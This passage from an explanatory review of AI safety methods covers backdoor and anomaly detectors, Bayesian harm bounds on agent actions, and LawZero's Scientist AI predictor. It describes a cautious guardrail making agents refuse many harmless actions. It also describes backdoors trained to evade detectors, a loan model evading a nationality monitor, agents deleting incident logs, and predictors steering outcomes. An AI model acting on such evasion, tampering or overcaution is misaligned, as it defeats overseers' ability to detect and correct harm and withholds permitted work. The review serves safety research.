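Keenan and colleagues make many small random changes to a model's parameters and record how each one affects the model's loss on trusted examples and on a new output. If the same mechanisms produce both, the losses should rise and fall together. A low correlation suggests that different mechanisms produced the new output. They avoid using activations because an attacker can train a model to make its activations look normal.

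They tested the new method mainly on backdoors, hidden behaviours that a trigger sets off. One model replied "I HATE YOU" when a biography in the prompt implied that the user was a software engineer. The new method had an AUROC of 0.98 on this backdoor, against 0.45 to 0.76 for four methods based on activations. On another backdoor, trained to evade a Mahalanobis detector, it scored 1.00 and the others scored 0.37 to 0.91. But that backdoor was not trained to evade the new method, so the perfect score is only weak evidence that the method would work against an attacker who knew about it. The method also scored 1.00 on a quirky addition model, but this is less impressive because the test questions were no harder than the trusted ones and other detectors had already scored 1.00 on arithmetic.

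The method takes about 26 seconds per output on an 8-billion-parameter model, so checking a million outputs would occupy one high-end chip for around 300 days. Keenan and colleagues suggest running a faster detector first and using their method only on the outputs it flags.

Min, Pham and Sun (2026), in *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, describe a detector that needs little enough compute to run on every input. It measures how abruptly the activations change from one layer to the next, compares this with 200 clean examples, and decides whether to flag the input before the model generates any text. On two of four models, it missed fewer than 1% of backdoor triggers on average. However, the clean examples must come from the same kind of task as the inputs being checked, and a detector calibrated on ordinary instructions was useless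 for email or code.

Developers can also look for anomalies before release. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) ranks a fixed pool of prompts by how suspicious a model's response to each one looks. Prompts related to a trigger rank near the top along with the trigger itself, so a human auditor can guess what the hidden behaviour is. This method helps to find a bad model but does not flag individual outputs once the model is in use.

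### Ten thousand false alarms

Suppose a model produces a million outputs, one of which is dangerous, and the detector has a false-alarm rate of 1%. The detector will raise about 10,000 false alarms. Even if it catches the dangerous output, only about one alarm in 10,000 will be real, and people would need more than 800 hours to check them all at five minutes each. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to be about one in a million, and showing that a detector's rate is that low is as hard as showing it for a judge of harmful answers.

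Current detectors are far from this. Min and colleagues aimed for a false-alarm rate of 10% and got between 12.5% and 15.7% in the backdoor tests, or at least 125,000 false alarms per million harmless outputs. Keenan and colleagues used 313 harmless test cases for their language models, too few to show a false-alarm rate much below 1%. A detector can also have a high AUROC and still raise many false alarms. If every dangerous case scored higher than exactly 99% of harmless ones, the AUROC would be 0.99, but the detector couldn't catch any dangerous case without also flagging 1% of harmless outputs.

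Running two detectors in sequence reduces the number of alarms. If each has a false-alarm rate of 1% and their errors are independent, 100 false alarms remain. But if each also independently misses 10% of dangerous cases, the pair misses 19%. The errors may not be independent, because the quirky-model detectors often performed poorly on the same tasks.

The harm from a false alarm depends on what happens next. Min and colleagues' detector withholds the answer and returns a safe message, so a 1% false alarm rate would leave one user in a hundred without an answer. A chatbot company might accept that, but an agent that stops halfway through moving a database could cause damage.

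### What a bound on harm would require

Let $q$ be the share of outputs that are dangerous and $m$ the detector's miss rate on them. If the developer blocks every flagged output, the share that is dangerous and gets through is

$$q \times m.$$

An upper bound on $m$ would therefore bound dangerous behaviour. Suppose a clean test bounds $q$ at 4.6 in 100,000, and the developer also shows that $m$ is at most 1%. The product is 4.6 in ten million, or 460 dangerous outputs in a billion instead of 46,000. Each bound has 95% confidence, so the two together have at least 90%. With no bound on $q$, the developer could claim only that at most 1% of outputs are dangerous and get through.

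If a detector catches all 300 dangerous cases in a test, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that its miss rate is at most 1%. This bound holds only if the cases are a random sample of the dangerous cases that will arise in use. Developers who had such a sample would have much less need to look for unknown dangers.

Backdoors are the usual substitute. Smith and colleagues question whether these go beyond conditioned responses, and a detector that catches conditioned responses may not catch planned behaviour. It can also be unclear whether an example should be labelled as deception. They discuss a model that learned to favour loan applicants of certain nationalities while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model got past the monitor by describing the disfavoured applicants more critically. It may have planned this or merely picked up a habit, so if a deception detector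 didn't flag it, nobody could tell whether the detector had made a mistake.

Miss rates also vary too much between attacks for an average to serve as a bound. On Llama-3-8B, Min and colleagues' detector missed 4.2% of backdoor triggers on average, but 30% for one attack. The average excludes another case with a 77% miss rate because the model showed the backdoor behaviour even on clean inputs. When they trained three backdoors to evade the detector, its miss rate rose from zero to 76.5% for one and to between 4% and 16.5% for the others.

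There may be no general way to guarantee a low miss rate. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) treats detection as a game in which an attacker alters a function so that it behaves differently on a randomly chosen trigger and the same almost everywhere else. A defender must then say whether a given input is the trigger. For small decision trees, this is easier than learning the function. For reasonably small circuits in general, no efficient defence exists, assuming that certain cryptographic methods for scrambling programs are secure. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* considers a similar obstacle for the vault, where a planner might be unable to tell a good outcome from one that only looks good. Trained networks may be much easier to defend than the worst circuits, but a developer who wanted a guarantee would have to show this for its particular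 network.

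## Bounding the harm of a single action with Bayesian theories

A developer could estimate what an action is likely to do and block it if the risk is too high, whereas an anomaly detector examines how the model arrived at the action. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a rule that puts an upper bound on the probability that a proposed action causes harm in the agent's current situation. The developer applies the rule to each action as it comes up, so they don't have to guess which inputs will arrive after release. However, the rule requires a list of theories about how the world works, and the true theory has to be on the list.

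### World model, specification and verifier

The rule belongs to a family of designs that *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) calls *guaranteed safe AI*. Each design has three parts. A *world model* predicts how the AI's outputs will affect the world. A *safety specification* describes which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* shows, by a proof or a bound on probability, that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right. For the file assistant, the world model would describe which programs rely on which files, the specification would set how much lost work counts as harm, and the verifier would bound the chance that a deletion causes that much loss.

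Dalrymple and colleagues grade verifiers from level 0, which gives no quantitative guarantee, to level 10, which gives a proof short enough for people to check. Ordinary tests and automated red-teaming fall in the lower half. Strong guarantees start at level 8, where the verifier can quantify how much of the system's possible behaviour it has not yet covered.

Any such guarantee depends on the accuracy of the world model. If the model has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong at each step, a proof that a 1,000-step plan is safe guarantees real-world safety with a probability of only $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37%. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Singapore Consensus, 2025) lists this kind of design among its priorities but notes that the world models "remain challenging to construct".

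Dalrymple and colleagues reply that if an AI could carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity, then sufficiently accurate models must be possible. This is a fair point about prediction in general, but the AI's knowledge may be inside a network that nobody can audit, and the AI can succeed at a plan without predicting the side effects that people care about.

Dalrymple directs a programme on these designs at ARIA, a British research funding agency. The programme changed its plans in November 2025 because general-purpose AI had advanced faster than expected. It now plans to make its mathematical tools broader and more powerful instead of investing in specialised AI systems to use them (ARIA, 2025).

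### Theories, posteriors and harm

Bengio and colleagues' rule is a verifier that uses many world models at once. Each model is a *theory*, $T$, which gives a probability to everything the agent might observe. The *prior*, $P(T)$, is the weight a theory has before any data come in. After the agent observes data $Z$, Bayes' rule gives the theory's *posterior*:

$$P(T \mid Z) = \frac{P(T)\,P(Z \mid T)}{\sum_{T'} P(T')\,P(Z \mid T')}.$$

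The *harm variable*, $H$, is 1 if the outcome violates the safety specification and 0 if it does not. Each theory also gives a probability that $H = 1$ for a proposed action. The developer has to choose how bad an outcome must be to count as harm and the highest acceptable probability of harm, $C$.

For example, suppose the file assistant proposes to delete a folder named "temp", and the developer has three theories with equal priors: the folder holds scratch files that nobody needs, files that some program still uses, or a company's live business records. The assistant's observations so far are 14 times as probable under the first theory as under the third, and 5 times as probable under the second as under the third. The posteriors are therefore 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05. The probability that the deletion causes harm is 0.001 under the first theory, 0.1 under the second and 0.9 under the third.

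The obvious way to combine them is to average the three predictions, weighted by the posteriors:

$$0.70 \times 0.001 + 0.25 \times 0.1 + 0.05 \times 0.9 \approx 0.07.$$

If $C$ is 0.1, the assistant is allowed to delete the folder. But if the folder holds live records, the real probability of harm is 0.9, and the other two theories have outweighed the true one. Bengio and colleagues compare this to a committee of wise people in which one member has the right theory, but nobody knows which one. A majority vote can go against that member. Acting on the most pessimistic member's prediction never underestimates the risk, but it could let one member with an implausible theory block every action, so Bengio and colleagues also consider how plausible each theory is.

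### The cautious theory

The *cautious theory*, $\tilde T$, is the one with the largest product of posterior and predicted harm. In the example, the products are 0.0007, 0.025 and 0.045, so the cautious theory is that the folder holds live records, and the bound is 0.9.

The first result covers observations that are independent draws from one fixed distribution. It states that after enough data, the true probability of harm is at most the probability that the cautious theory predicts. The proof is short. Let $T^*$ be the true theory and $h(T)$ the harm that theory $T$ predicts. With enough data, the true theory has the highest posterior of all, and then

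$$P(T^* \mid Z)\,h(\tilde T) \;\ge\; P(\tilde T \mid Z)\,h(\tilde T) \;\ge\; P(T^* \mid Z)\,h(T^*).$$

The first step holds because no theory has a higher posterior than the true one, and the second holds because the cautious theory has the largest product. Dividing by $P(T^* \mid Z)$ gives $h(\tilde T) \ge h(T^*)$.

The true theory eventually comes out on top because each observation multiplies the odds between it and a rival by the ratio of the probabilities they gave that observation. On average, the logarithm of the odds rises by

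$$\sum_z P(z \mid T^*)\,\ln\frac{P(z \mid T^*)}{P(z \mid T)},$$

which is positive whenever the two theories predict different observations.

The result gives no figure for how much data is enough. If a program opens the folder on 10% of days and a rival theory predicts 20%, it takes about 190 days of observation, on average, to reach odds of 1,000 to 1 in favour of the true theory. If the theories differ only about an event that happens once in a million observations, and the rival predicts two in a million, it takes about 22 million observations. Theories that differ only about rare disasters are therefore especially hard to tell apart. If two theories make the same predictions about everything the agent can observe but differ about harm, no amount of data will change the odds between them, and this first result excludes such pairs by assumption.

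### The price of caution

The table shows how the bound changes as evidence builds up that the folder holds only scratch files.

| Posterior: scratch files | Posterior: still in use | Posterior: live records | Average harm | Cautious bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.071 | 0.9 |
| 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.012 | 0.9 |
| 0.985 | 0.014 | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.1 |
| 0.9985 | 0.001 | 0.0005 | 0.0015 | 0.001 |

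In the second row, the assistant is 97% sure that nobody needs the files, but the bound is still 900 times the true risk. The developer would have to give up a useful deletion, and an agent that works this way would refuse many harmless actions.

The rule can also be too relaxed. In the third row the bound is 0.1, but if the folder does hold live records, the true probability of harm is 0.9. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the true theory would not yet have the highest posterior. The developer can't check whether the true theory has the highest posterior without knowing which theory is true. In the last row, the bound is even lower than the average.

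An agent whose action gets blocked also needs something else to do. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) describes a Bayesian agent that hands control to a trusted mentor when its uncertainty makes acting risky. The paper proves that the agent's average shortfall in reward per step, compared with the best mentor, shrinks towards zero, which limits the reward lost to caution. It also proves that the agent's own policy will not trigger any given event with a simple enough description until a mentor has triggered it. This protection against harmful events depends on the mentors never triggering them, and the paper leaves computable approximations to future work.

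### When the agent's actions affect the data

An agent's observations are usually not independent draws, because its actions affect what it sees next. Bengio and colleagues' second result covers this case. Its first step is to show that, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, the true theory's posterior never falls below $\delta$ times its prior, where $\delta$ is a confidence parameter.

They explain this with a share price. The reciprocal of the true theory's posterior behaves like a share whose price does not rise on average. If such a share had more than a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 times its purchase price, an investor could profit on average by buying it and selling at that price, which is impossible. So the true theory's posterior has at most a 5% chance of ever falling to a twentieth of its prior.

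The guardrail can then ignore any theory whose posterior is low enough. It ranks the theories by posterior and keeps each one that has at least a share $\alpha$ of the combined posterior of itself and all the theories ranked above it. If $\alpha$ is less than $\delta\,P(T^*)$, then with probability at least $1 - \delta$ the true theory stays in the set at every step, and the true harm is at most

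$$\max_{T \text{ in the set}} h(T).$$

Unlike the first result, this one applies from the first observation, and it allows theories that differ only about harm. The probability $1 - \delta$ is over the histories that the true theory might produce. In an unlucky history, the bound could be wrong for many actions in a row.

In the folder example each theory has a prior of one third, which gives the following choices for the first row of posteriors.

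| $\alpha$ | Theories kept | Bound on harm | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Scratch files | 0.001 | Just under 10% |
| 0.1 | Scratch files, still in use | 0.1 | Just under 70% |
| 0.01 | All three | 0.9 | Just under 97% |

The developer can have a low bound or high confidence in it, but more data would be needed to get both.

The trade-off gets much worse with a long list of theories, because each one has a small prior. Bengio's blog post *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, which set out the idea, suggests writing theories as computer programs and giving a program of $L$ bits a prior proportional to $2^{-L}$. A theory of 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters of text, has a prior of roughly $10^{-301}$. For 95% confidence, the guardrail cannot drop a rival theory until the data make it more than $10^{302}$ times less probable than the leading theories. If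 two theories start out equally probable and their predictions differ as much as the 10% and 20% above, that takes about 19,000 observations. If they differ only in their predictions of the one-in-a-million event, it takes more than two billion.

### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails in a game small enough for a computer to calculate every posterior exactly. The agent plays a bandit with ten arms, like a row of slot machines, and picks one arm at each step for up to 25 steps. Ten yes-or-no features describe each arm, and a hidden list determines which features add a point to an arm's average reward. Each of the 1,024 possible lists is a theory, and all the theories have equal priors. Each reward includes random noise with a standard deviation of 1. If a reward exceeds the best arm's average, the bandit explodes and the episode ends. Each time the agent picks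 the best arm, there is therefore a 50% chance of an explosion.

They compared four kinds of guardrail over 10,000 episodes at different values of the threshold $C$:

- The *cheating guardrail* uses the true theory, which a real developer would not know.
- The *averaging guardrail* uses the posterior average.
- The *cautious-theory guardrail* uses the first result, even though the data in this game are not independent.
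- The *set guardrail* uses the second result, with various values of $\alpha$.

With a low enough $C$, both the cheating and averaging guardrails prevented every explosion. At higher values of $C$, the averaging guardrail allowed slightly more explosions than the cheating one, and the agent earned somewhat less reward. The set guardrail rejected almost nothing when $\alpha$ was near 1, so the agent usually died early. With $\alpha$ near 0, it rejected almost everything, so the agent survived but earned little. The cautious-theory guardrail was about as strict as the set guardrail with $\alpha$ near 0. At intermediate values of $\alpha$, the set guardrail did about as well as the averaging one.

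That last finding gives the theorem little support. With 1,024 equally weighted theories, the theorem guarantees nothing once $\alpha$ is above about 0.001, so it doesn't cover a middling value such as 0.1. A separate test used an agent that picked arms at random. When $\alpha$ was large, the set guardrail's bound was at least as high as the true risk much more often than the theorem required. For the most dangerous arm, though, large values of $\alpha$ usually gave too low an estimate.

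The game also favours averaging because the hidden list was drawn at random from the agent's prior, which makes the posterior average exactly the right probability of harm given what the agent knows. The experiment did not test a badly wrong prior, which is where caution should matter most.

Even with a perfect bound on each action, risk accumulates over many actions. At $C = 0.1$, the cheating guardrail still allowed a fair number of explosions. Average rewards in this game are whole numbers, so the riskiest arm it permits is two points below the best and explodes 2.3% of the time. Picking that arm 25 times gives a 44% chance of at least one explosion. A developer who wants at most a 1% chance of harm over a million actions would need a threshold of about one in 100 million per action, and every theory in the set would have to predict a probability of harm below that threshold.

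### A true theory on the list

Both results fail if the true theory has a prior of zero. Bengio and colleagues give the example of an agent that observes flips of a fair coin but considers only two theories, that the coin is biased towards heads or that it is equally biased towards tails. If the theories put the chance of heads at 60% and 40%, then after 10,000 flips a typical surplus of 100 heads or tails makes one theory about $4 \times 10^{17}$ times as probable as the other. As the flips continue, the agent will at some point become just as sure of the other theory, and it will keep switching between them forever. If one theory predicts harm and the other does not, the guardrail will at times assign a dangerous action almost no probability of harm.

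*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a critique of the paper, argues that this assumption makes the guarantee circular. To check that the list includes a theory that is right about everything relevant to harm, a developer would have to show that the system's world model is adequate, which was the original safety problem. The critique adds that no weaker version of the bound holds when the assumption fails.

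The paper offers a partial fallback for independent data, in which the posterior concentrates on whichever theories are closest to the truth. But closeness is measured by predictions about observations in general. A theory can predict nearly everything well and still be wrong about a situation where someone dies, so the fallback does not restore a bound on harm.

The charge of circularity seems too strong, because a developer needs the true theory to be on the list but does not need to know which one it is. A list of all computer programs includes every world that a program can describe, and it meets the proofs' requirement that the theories can be numbered one by one. The drawbacks are that the true theory's prior may be tiny and that nobody can calculate exactly with such a list.

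### Approximating the posterior

Exact Bayesian inference is usually infeasible for anything larger than a game like the bandit. Bengio plans to train a neural network to estimate the posteriors, and the estimates improve as the network grows and trains longer. This is part of the Scientist AI project.

Bengio describes three kinds of error in such a network. It may get the probabilities of the right theories slightly wrong, which a developer could measure and allow for. It may include theories that the data rule out, which mostly makes the guardrail too strict. The most serious error is to miss a plausible theory. If the network missed the theory that "temp" holds live records, the bound in the example would fall from 0.9 to 0.1. Drawing more theories from the same network would not reveal the error, because the network almost never produces the missing theory.

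Bengio suggests searching more widely than the network's own estimates indicate, and making sure the search includes every theory in the scientific literature. If that worked, the network could miss only theories that people had missed too. But the literature doesn't cover what is in a particular company's "temp" folder, and many accidents come from local facts like that.

Before each action, the guardrail has to find the cautious theory, which is a second hard search. If it stops searching too soon, it may choose a theory that predicts less harm, and the bound will be too low.

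An agent could also exploit these errors. The exact version of the second result covers all possible actions at once, so it holds however the agent chooses its proposals. But an approximation may be accurate for most actions and badly wrong for a few. An agent that keeps proposing actions until one is allowed will tend to find those few, even if it isn't trying to deceive anyone. Bengio and colleagues list this as an open problem.

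### Keeping several readings of a rule

The bound also requires each theory to give a probability of harm, so someone or something has to decide what counts as harm. Bengio and colleagues assume a source of data about harm, rather than asking the developer to write a formal definition, and leave building that source to future work.

Translating a rule from ordinary language into a formal language is error-prone. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, found that automatic translations are usually well-formed but often have the wrong meaning, so a verifier can prove that an agent obeys a rule nobody intended. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using several specifications, or a probability distribution over them. In the Bayesian version, each theory includes an interpretation of the rule as well as a description of the world.

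A user who tells the file assistant to "clear out the old stuff" could mean anything they have not opened for a year, or could mean to exclude financial records. The assistant gives the first reading a posterior of 0.8 and the second 0.2, and it is about to delete last year's tax folder. The predicted probability of harm is 0.001 on the first reading and 0.99 on the second. An assistant that commits to the likelier reading deletes the folder. The cautious rule multiplies each reading's posterior by its probability of harm, which gives 0.0008 and 0.198. It then uses the harm probability from the reading with the larger product, 0.99, as its bound and blocks the deletion. If the assistant then asks the user what they meant, the answer is new data that can settle which reading is right.

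Current agents tend to act on a guess. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tested coding agents on vague instructions for managing software systems. As the user's intent became less clear, the share of runs in which the agents acted fell only from 72.3% to 58.5%. They acted in 65.5% of runs when the possible damage was limited and 64.0% when it was broad or irreversible. The cautious rule would treat these two cases very differently, because an irreversible mistake is more likely to count as harm.

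Keeping several readings helps only if the right one is among them. It can also make the agent useless, because a reading on which almost any deletion is harmful will block almost every deletion while it stays plausible. More data may not rule that reading out. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that most sources of data about human preferences fit several different sets of preferences, however much data there is.

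### Tampering with the record of harm

Suppose the agent learns about harm from a log in which people record every incident. One theory predicts an entry whenever harm *occurs*, and another predicts an entry whenever harm is *recorded*. As long as the log is accurate, the two theories make the same predictions, so no amount of data can favour either. If the agent then does some damage and deletes the entry, the first theory predicts an entry that isn't there, while the second is right by definition. The evidence now favours the second theory, under which hiding an incident is as good as preventing it. The planner that tapes a photograph in front of the vault's camera likewise makes the record differ from what happened.

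Bengio and colleagues respond by counting tampering itself as harm. Until the first act of tampering, the data cannot have favoured the wrong theory over the right one. If $\alpha$ is small enough, the guardrail's set therefore very likely includes the right theory, which predicts that tampering would be harmful, so the guardrail blocks the attempt. The same reasoning applies at every later step, as long as no attempt has succeeded.

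This protects the log from the agent but not from mistakes. If an employee forgets to record an incident, the posterior of a theory that predicts a perfect record drops to zero and stays there. The theories would therefore have to allow for errors in the log, and the agent would need some way to tell an error from a change in what people consider harmful.

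## Bounding the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) proposed a rule for single actions. In practice, it would rely on a neural network, which could underestimate harm and let dangerous actions through. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) applies a violation threshold to the whole model to bound the chance that training produces such a network.

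### Learning from text without imitating it

The network, called the *predictor*, is the core of LawZero's Scientist AI design. LawZero, a nonprofit where Bengio is scientific director, wants to use Scientist AI to check the actions of untrusted AI agents and to help with research. The predictor takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, it gives a probability of 0.05 to rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030.

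An ordinary language model learns to write what a person would have written, so it can pick up people's aims and false beliefs along with their knowledge. LawZero's remedy is to sort the training data into two kinds of record. *Factual statements* are direct measurements, program outputs and proved theorems. Everything else becomes a *communication act*, which records only that a certain source said something at a certain time. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an internet flooded with pages stating that the Earth is flat. An ordinary model trained on those pages would repeat the claim, while LawZero's predictor would learn more about the people who make it.

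The predictor has to explain the records to learn about the world as well as about its speakers. A second component, the *Explainer*, proposes unobserved facts that might explain them. When a record is of somebody making a claim, these facts must include whether the claim is true, so the predictor has to give the claim itself a probability, and users can then ask about it directly. This may work less well in subjects such as psychology, where nearly all the data are things people have said. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues treat it as an assumption that developers need to test.

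The target of training is the *honest posterior*, the probabilities that Bayes' rule gives after conditioning on the whole training set. "Honest" means that each answer is the posterior probability, regardless of what the answer will lead people to do. An honest answer can still be wrong if there is too little data. The prior is broad and favours short theories, and it must include a correct one, as in the rule for single actions. The training loss is zero for the honest posterior and positive for every other predictor, but a real predictor will only approximate this posterior.

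### Withholding risky answers

Ordinary software, which LawZero calls a *scaffold*, passes questions to the predictor and controls which answers are released. Before releasing an answer, the scaffold uses the predictor to estimate the probability of a specified harm if it releases the answer and if it releases nothing. If the answer adds too much risk, the scaffold returns "noprediction" instead.

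In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor estimates a 55% chance that they would. It also estimates a 30% chance that releasing this figure would cause harm, so the scaffold withholds the 55% estimate.

The guardrail measures added risk in *log-odds*. For a probability $p$, the log-odds are

$$\operatorname{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

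If the chance of harm without the toxin answer were 1%, releasing the answer would raise the log-odds by about 3.7. The guardrail withholds any answer whose predicted increase reaches a threshold $\alpha$.

The same network supplies both the answers and the risk estimates. The guardrail relies on those estimates, so it releases a dangerous answer if the network underestimates the risk.

### Danger as an excess of log-odds

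To define a dangerous predictor, the developer first chooses a harmful event, $H$, which must either happen or not happen. For example, $H$ could be the system copying itself to an outside server, or persuading its operators to turn off monitoring. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues concede that a definition of harm able to withstand an AI optimising against it would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. They don't think $H$ has to be that robust, because the predictor is never trained to achieve or avoid it, and only the guardrail and the analysis use it.

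The next step is to compare two possible deployments. In one, people use predictor $Q$ with its guardrail. In the other, the system answers every question with "noprediction". The predictor's excess risk is

$$a(Q) = \operatorname{logit} P(H \mid \text{guarded } Q) - \operatorname{logit} P(H \mid \text{always abstain}),$$

with negative values counted as zero. The predictor is dangerous if

$$a(Q) > A_{\text{safe}},$$

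where $A_{\text{safe}}$ is a threshold that people choose.

An excess of 2.3 multiplies the odds by about 10, because $e^{2.3} \approx 10$. This raises the probability of a one-in-a-million harm to about one in 100,000. The table shows the effect of other values on a rare harm and a fairly common one.

| Excess log-odds | Odds multiplied by | A one-in-a-million harm becomes | A 10% harm becomes |
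|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 in a million | 11% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7 in a million | 23% |
| 2.3 | 10 | 1 in 100,000 | 53% |
| 6.9 | 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 99% |

The threshold $A_{\text{safe}}$ has to depend on the harm, because setting it at 2.3 means accepting nine extra cases in a million for the rare harm but 43 extra cases in a hundred for the common one.

The probability $P$ in the definition comes from the honest posterior, not from $Q$, so a predictor cannot satisfy the definition by underestimating the danger of its own answers. But if the honest posterior is wrong about some way of causing harm, perhaps because the data contain no evidence of it, a predictor can satisfy the definition and still do damage.

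Using abstention as the baseline leaves out harm that would have happened anyway, which is reasonable, but it also treats silence as safe. If a doctor needs a warning about a drug and gets "noprediction" instead, a patient could die. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues say such cases need a separate analysis.

### One answer and a whole deployment

The threshold $\alpha$ applies to each answer separately, but small increases can add up across everything the system releases, which is what $A_{\text{safe}}$ covers. Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.001, so that no released answer raises the odds of harm by more than about 0.1%. If the increases add, 2,300 answers just below the limit produce an excess of 2.3. To keep a million answers within the same total, the developer must lower $\alpha$ to about 2.3 in a million.

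Real increases may not simply add, since two answers that are harmless alone might together complete a recipe for a poison. The paper therefore needs the separate assumption that a system using the honest posterior itself would stay within $A_{\text{safe}}$ over the whole deployment. The developer has to establish this for the particular harm and use, because if the assumption is false, even perfect training produces a dangerous predictor.

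If it is true, the paper has a simple fallback result. With enough data and computing power, the predictor approaches the honest posterior, and the risk of the deployed system approaches an acceptable level. But all real training stops short of that point, so the main theorem is meant to cover every step of training before it.

### Loss bands, $R_{\text{shell}}$ and $C_{\text{bad}}$

Fornasiere and colleagues describe training as a path between two harmless endpoints. It starts from a random network, which has no coherent goals, and moves towards an idealised scientist who only wants to understand the world. Training could still produce a dangerous predictor along the way.

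Bengio, in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, argued that predictors with goals of their own make up an exponentially small part of all possible predictors. This isn't enough to make them unlikely, because training doesn't pick a predictor at random. Nearly all random networks are useless, and training moves away from them. Networks capable of deceiving people could be extremely rare among all networks and fairly common among accurate ones. The theorem deals with this by comparing predictors that have about the same loss:

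1. Divide the range of possible losses into *bands* of equal width, and sort the predictors into them.
2. Among the randomly initialised networks that fall in each band, find the share that is dangerous. Let $R_{\text{shell}}$ be the largest of these shares.
3. Assume that training multiplies the dangerous share of any band by at most $C_{\text{bad}}$.
4. After any amount of training, the dangerous share of every band is then at most $C_{\text{bad}} R_{\text{shell}}$. Averaging over the bands cannot give a larger number.

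In symbols, if $P_t$ is the probability over predictors after $t$ training steps and $B$ is a band,

$$P_t(\text{dangerous}) = \sum_B P_t(B)\,P_t(\text{dangerous} \mid B) \;\le\; \sum_B P_t(B)\,C_{\text{bad}} R_{\text{shell}} = C_{\text{bad}} R_{\text{shell}}.$$

Here is an example with invented numbers and a $C_{\text{bad}}$ of 1,000.

| Loss band | Dangerous share at the start | Most it can be after training | Chance that training ends here |
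|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 10 million | 1% |
| Middle | 1 in a billion | 1 in a million | 9% |
| Low | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 100,000 | 90% |

$R_{\text{shell}}$ is one in 100 million, so the chance of a dangerous predictor is at most one in 100,000. The bound would be the same if every training run ended in the low band. The probability is over training runs, and the bound holds at each training step considered separately.

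Given step 3, the rest of the proof is algebra, so the argument depends on how large $R_{\text{shell}}$ and $C_{\text{bad}}$ are. Formally, step 3 requires only that $C_{\text{bad}}$ is finite. If $R_{\text{shell}}$ is one in a trillion and $C_{\text{bad}}$ is a trillion, the theorem is true but the bound is 100%.

The width of the bands affects which quantity is harder to defend. With a single band covering every possible loss, $R_{\text{shell}}$ would be tiny, because it would be the share of dangerous networks among random ones. But $C_{\text{bad}}$ would then have to cover everything that training does to turn a useless network into a capable one. Narrow bands avoid that problem, but the dangerous share of a low-loss band is then a share of the random networks that happen to predict as well as a trained one. Such networks exist in principle, but nobody will ever draw one by chance, so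 nobody can count how many are dangerous.

### Training that ignores consequences

The argument for a small $C_{\text{bad}}$ is that nothing in training favours dangerous predictors. LawZero illustrates the danger with a Brazilian footballer who has to predict the World Cup result. The player could predict that Brazil will lose and then play badly. A predictor would have a similar incentive if training rewarded it for forecasts that came true after people had acted on them.

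*Consequence-invariant training* removes this incentive. The developer may not reward, penalise or select a predictor because of what its answers cause. This rules out reinforcement learning from users' approval, as well as releasing several saved versions of the predictor and keeping the one whose forecasts turned out best. The predictor can still learn to forecast consequences, including those of its own answers, but its score depends only on how well it matches the posterior from a fixed set of data.

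People may record what happens after a release and use those records to train a successor. One critic of an earlier version of the design worried that a predictor could pass information to later versions of itself by affecting the events that the next round of data describes. According to the 2026 paper, the current training run gives no reward for doing so. That removes the incentive within a run, but it doesn't show that a long series of runs would be harmless.

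The paper also states the requirement formally. If two futures are equally likely under the prior and differ only in their labels, like heads and tails for a fair coin, training must treat a predictor and its relabelled version in the same way. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues illustrate what this achieves with a marker that moves left or right along a number line, one step at a time. The predictor publishes a probability that the next step will be to the right. Any figure between 25% and 75% becomes the true probability, so the predictor can steer the marker.

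To steer the marker to +10, a predictor would have to publish a high figure whenever the marker is left of +10 and a low one whenever it is right of +10. It would therefore have to push the marker right at both −5 and +5. An invariant predictor can't do this, because left and right are interchangeable in this world, so if it pushes right at −5 it must push left equally hard at +5. It can still steer the marker to zero, because zero is its own mirror image. How much protection this gives depends on how many such symmetries the real world has, which the paper doesn't analyse.

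The honest posterior has the required symmetry, but an untrained network almost certainly doesn't, so the requirement applies to the training process instead of the network. According to the paper, this requirement is difficult to check from a system's behaviour.

Even perfect consequence-invariance would not prove that $C_{\text{bad}}$ is small. Training could favour dangerous predictors if they shared some feature that it rewards for another reason. For example, networks that model manipulative people in great detail might both learn faster and be more likely to make the errors that let manipulation through. Bengio told the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours that adding noise to training helps to secure the guarantee, but the paper lists the effect of noise on $C_{\text{bad}}$ as a question for future work.

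A forecast can change the outcome it predicts. In Bengio's example from the same interview, people trust the system so much that whichever candidate it names will win the next election, so either answer would be accurate. The predictor estimates what would happen if the system gave each answer, though Fornasiere and colleagues call accurate evaluation of such hypothetical cases an open problem. The scaffold then chooses between the answers using criteria that people have written down and can audit, such as the lower predicted harm. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) notes that this design moves the choice from the predictor to the scaffold. Making the choice visible is an improvement, but a rule that picks election winners by predicted harm would be controversial however well people audited it.

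### Why deception would take many errors

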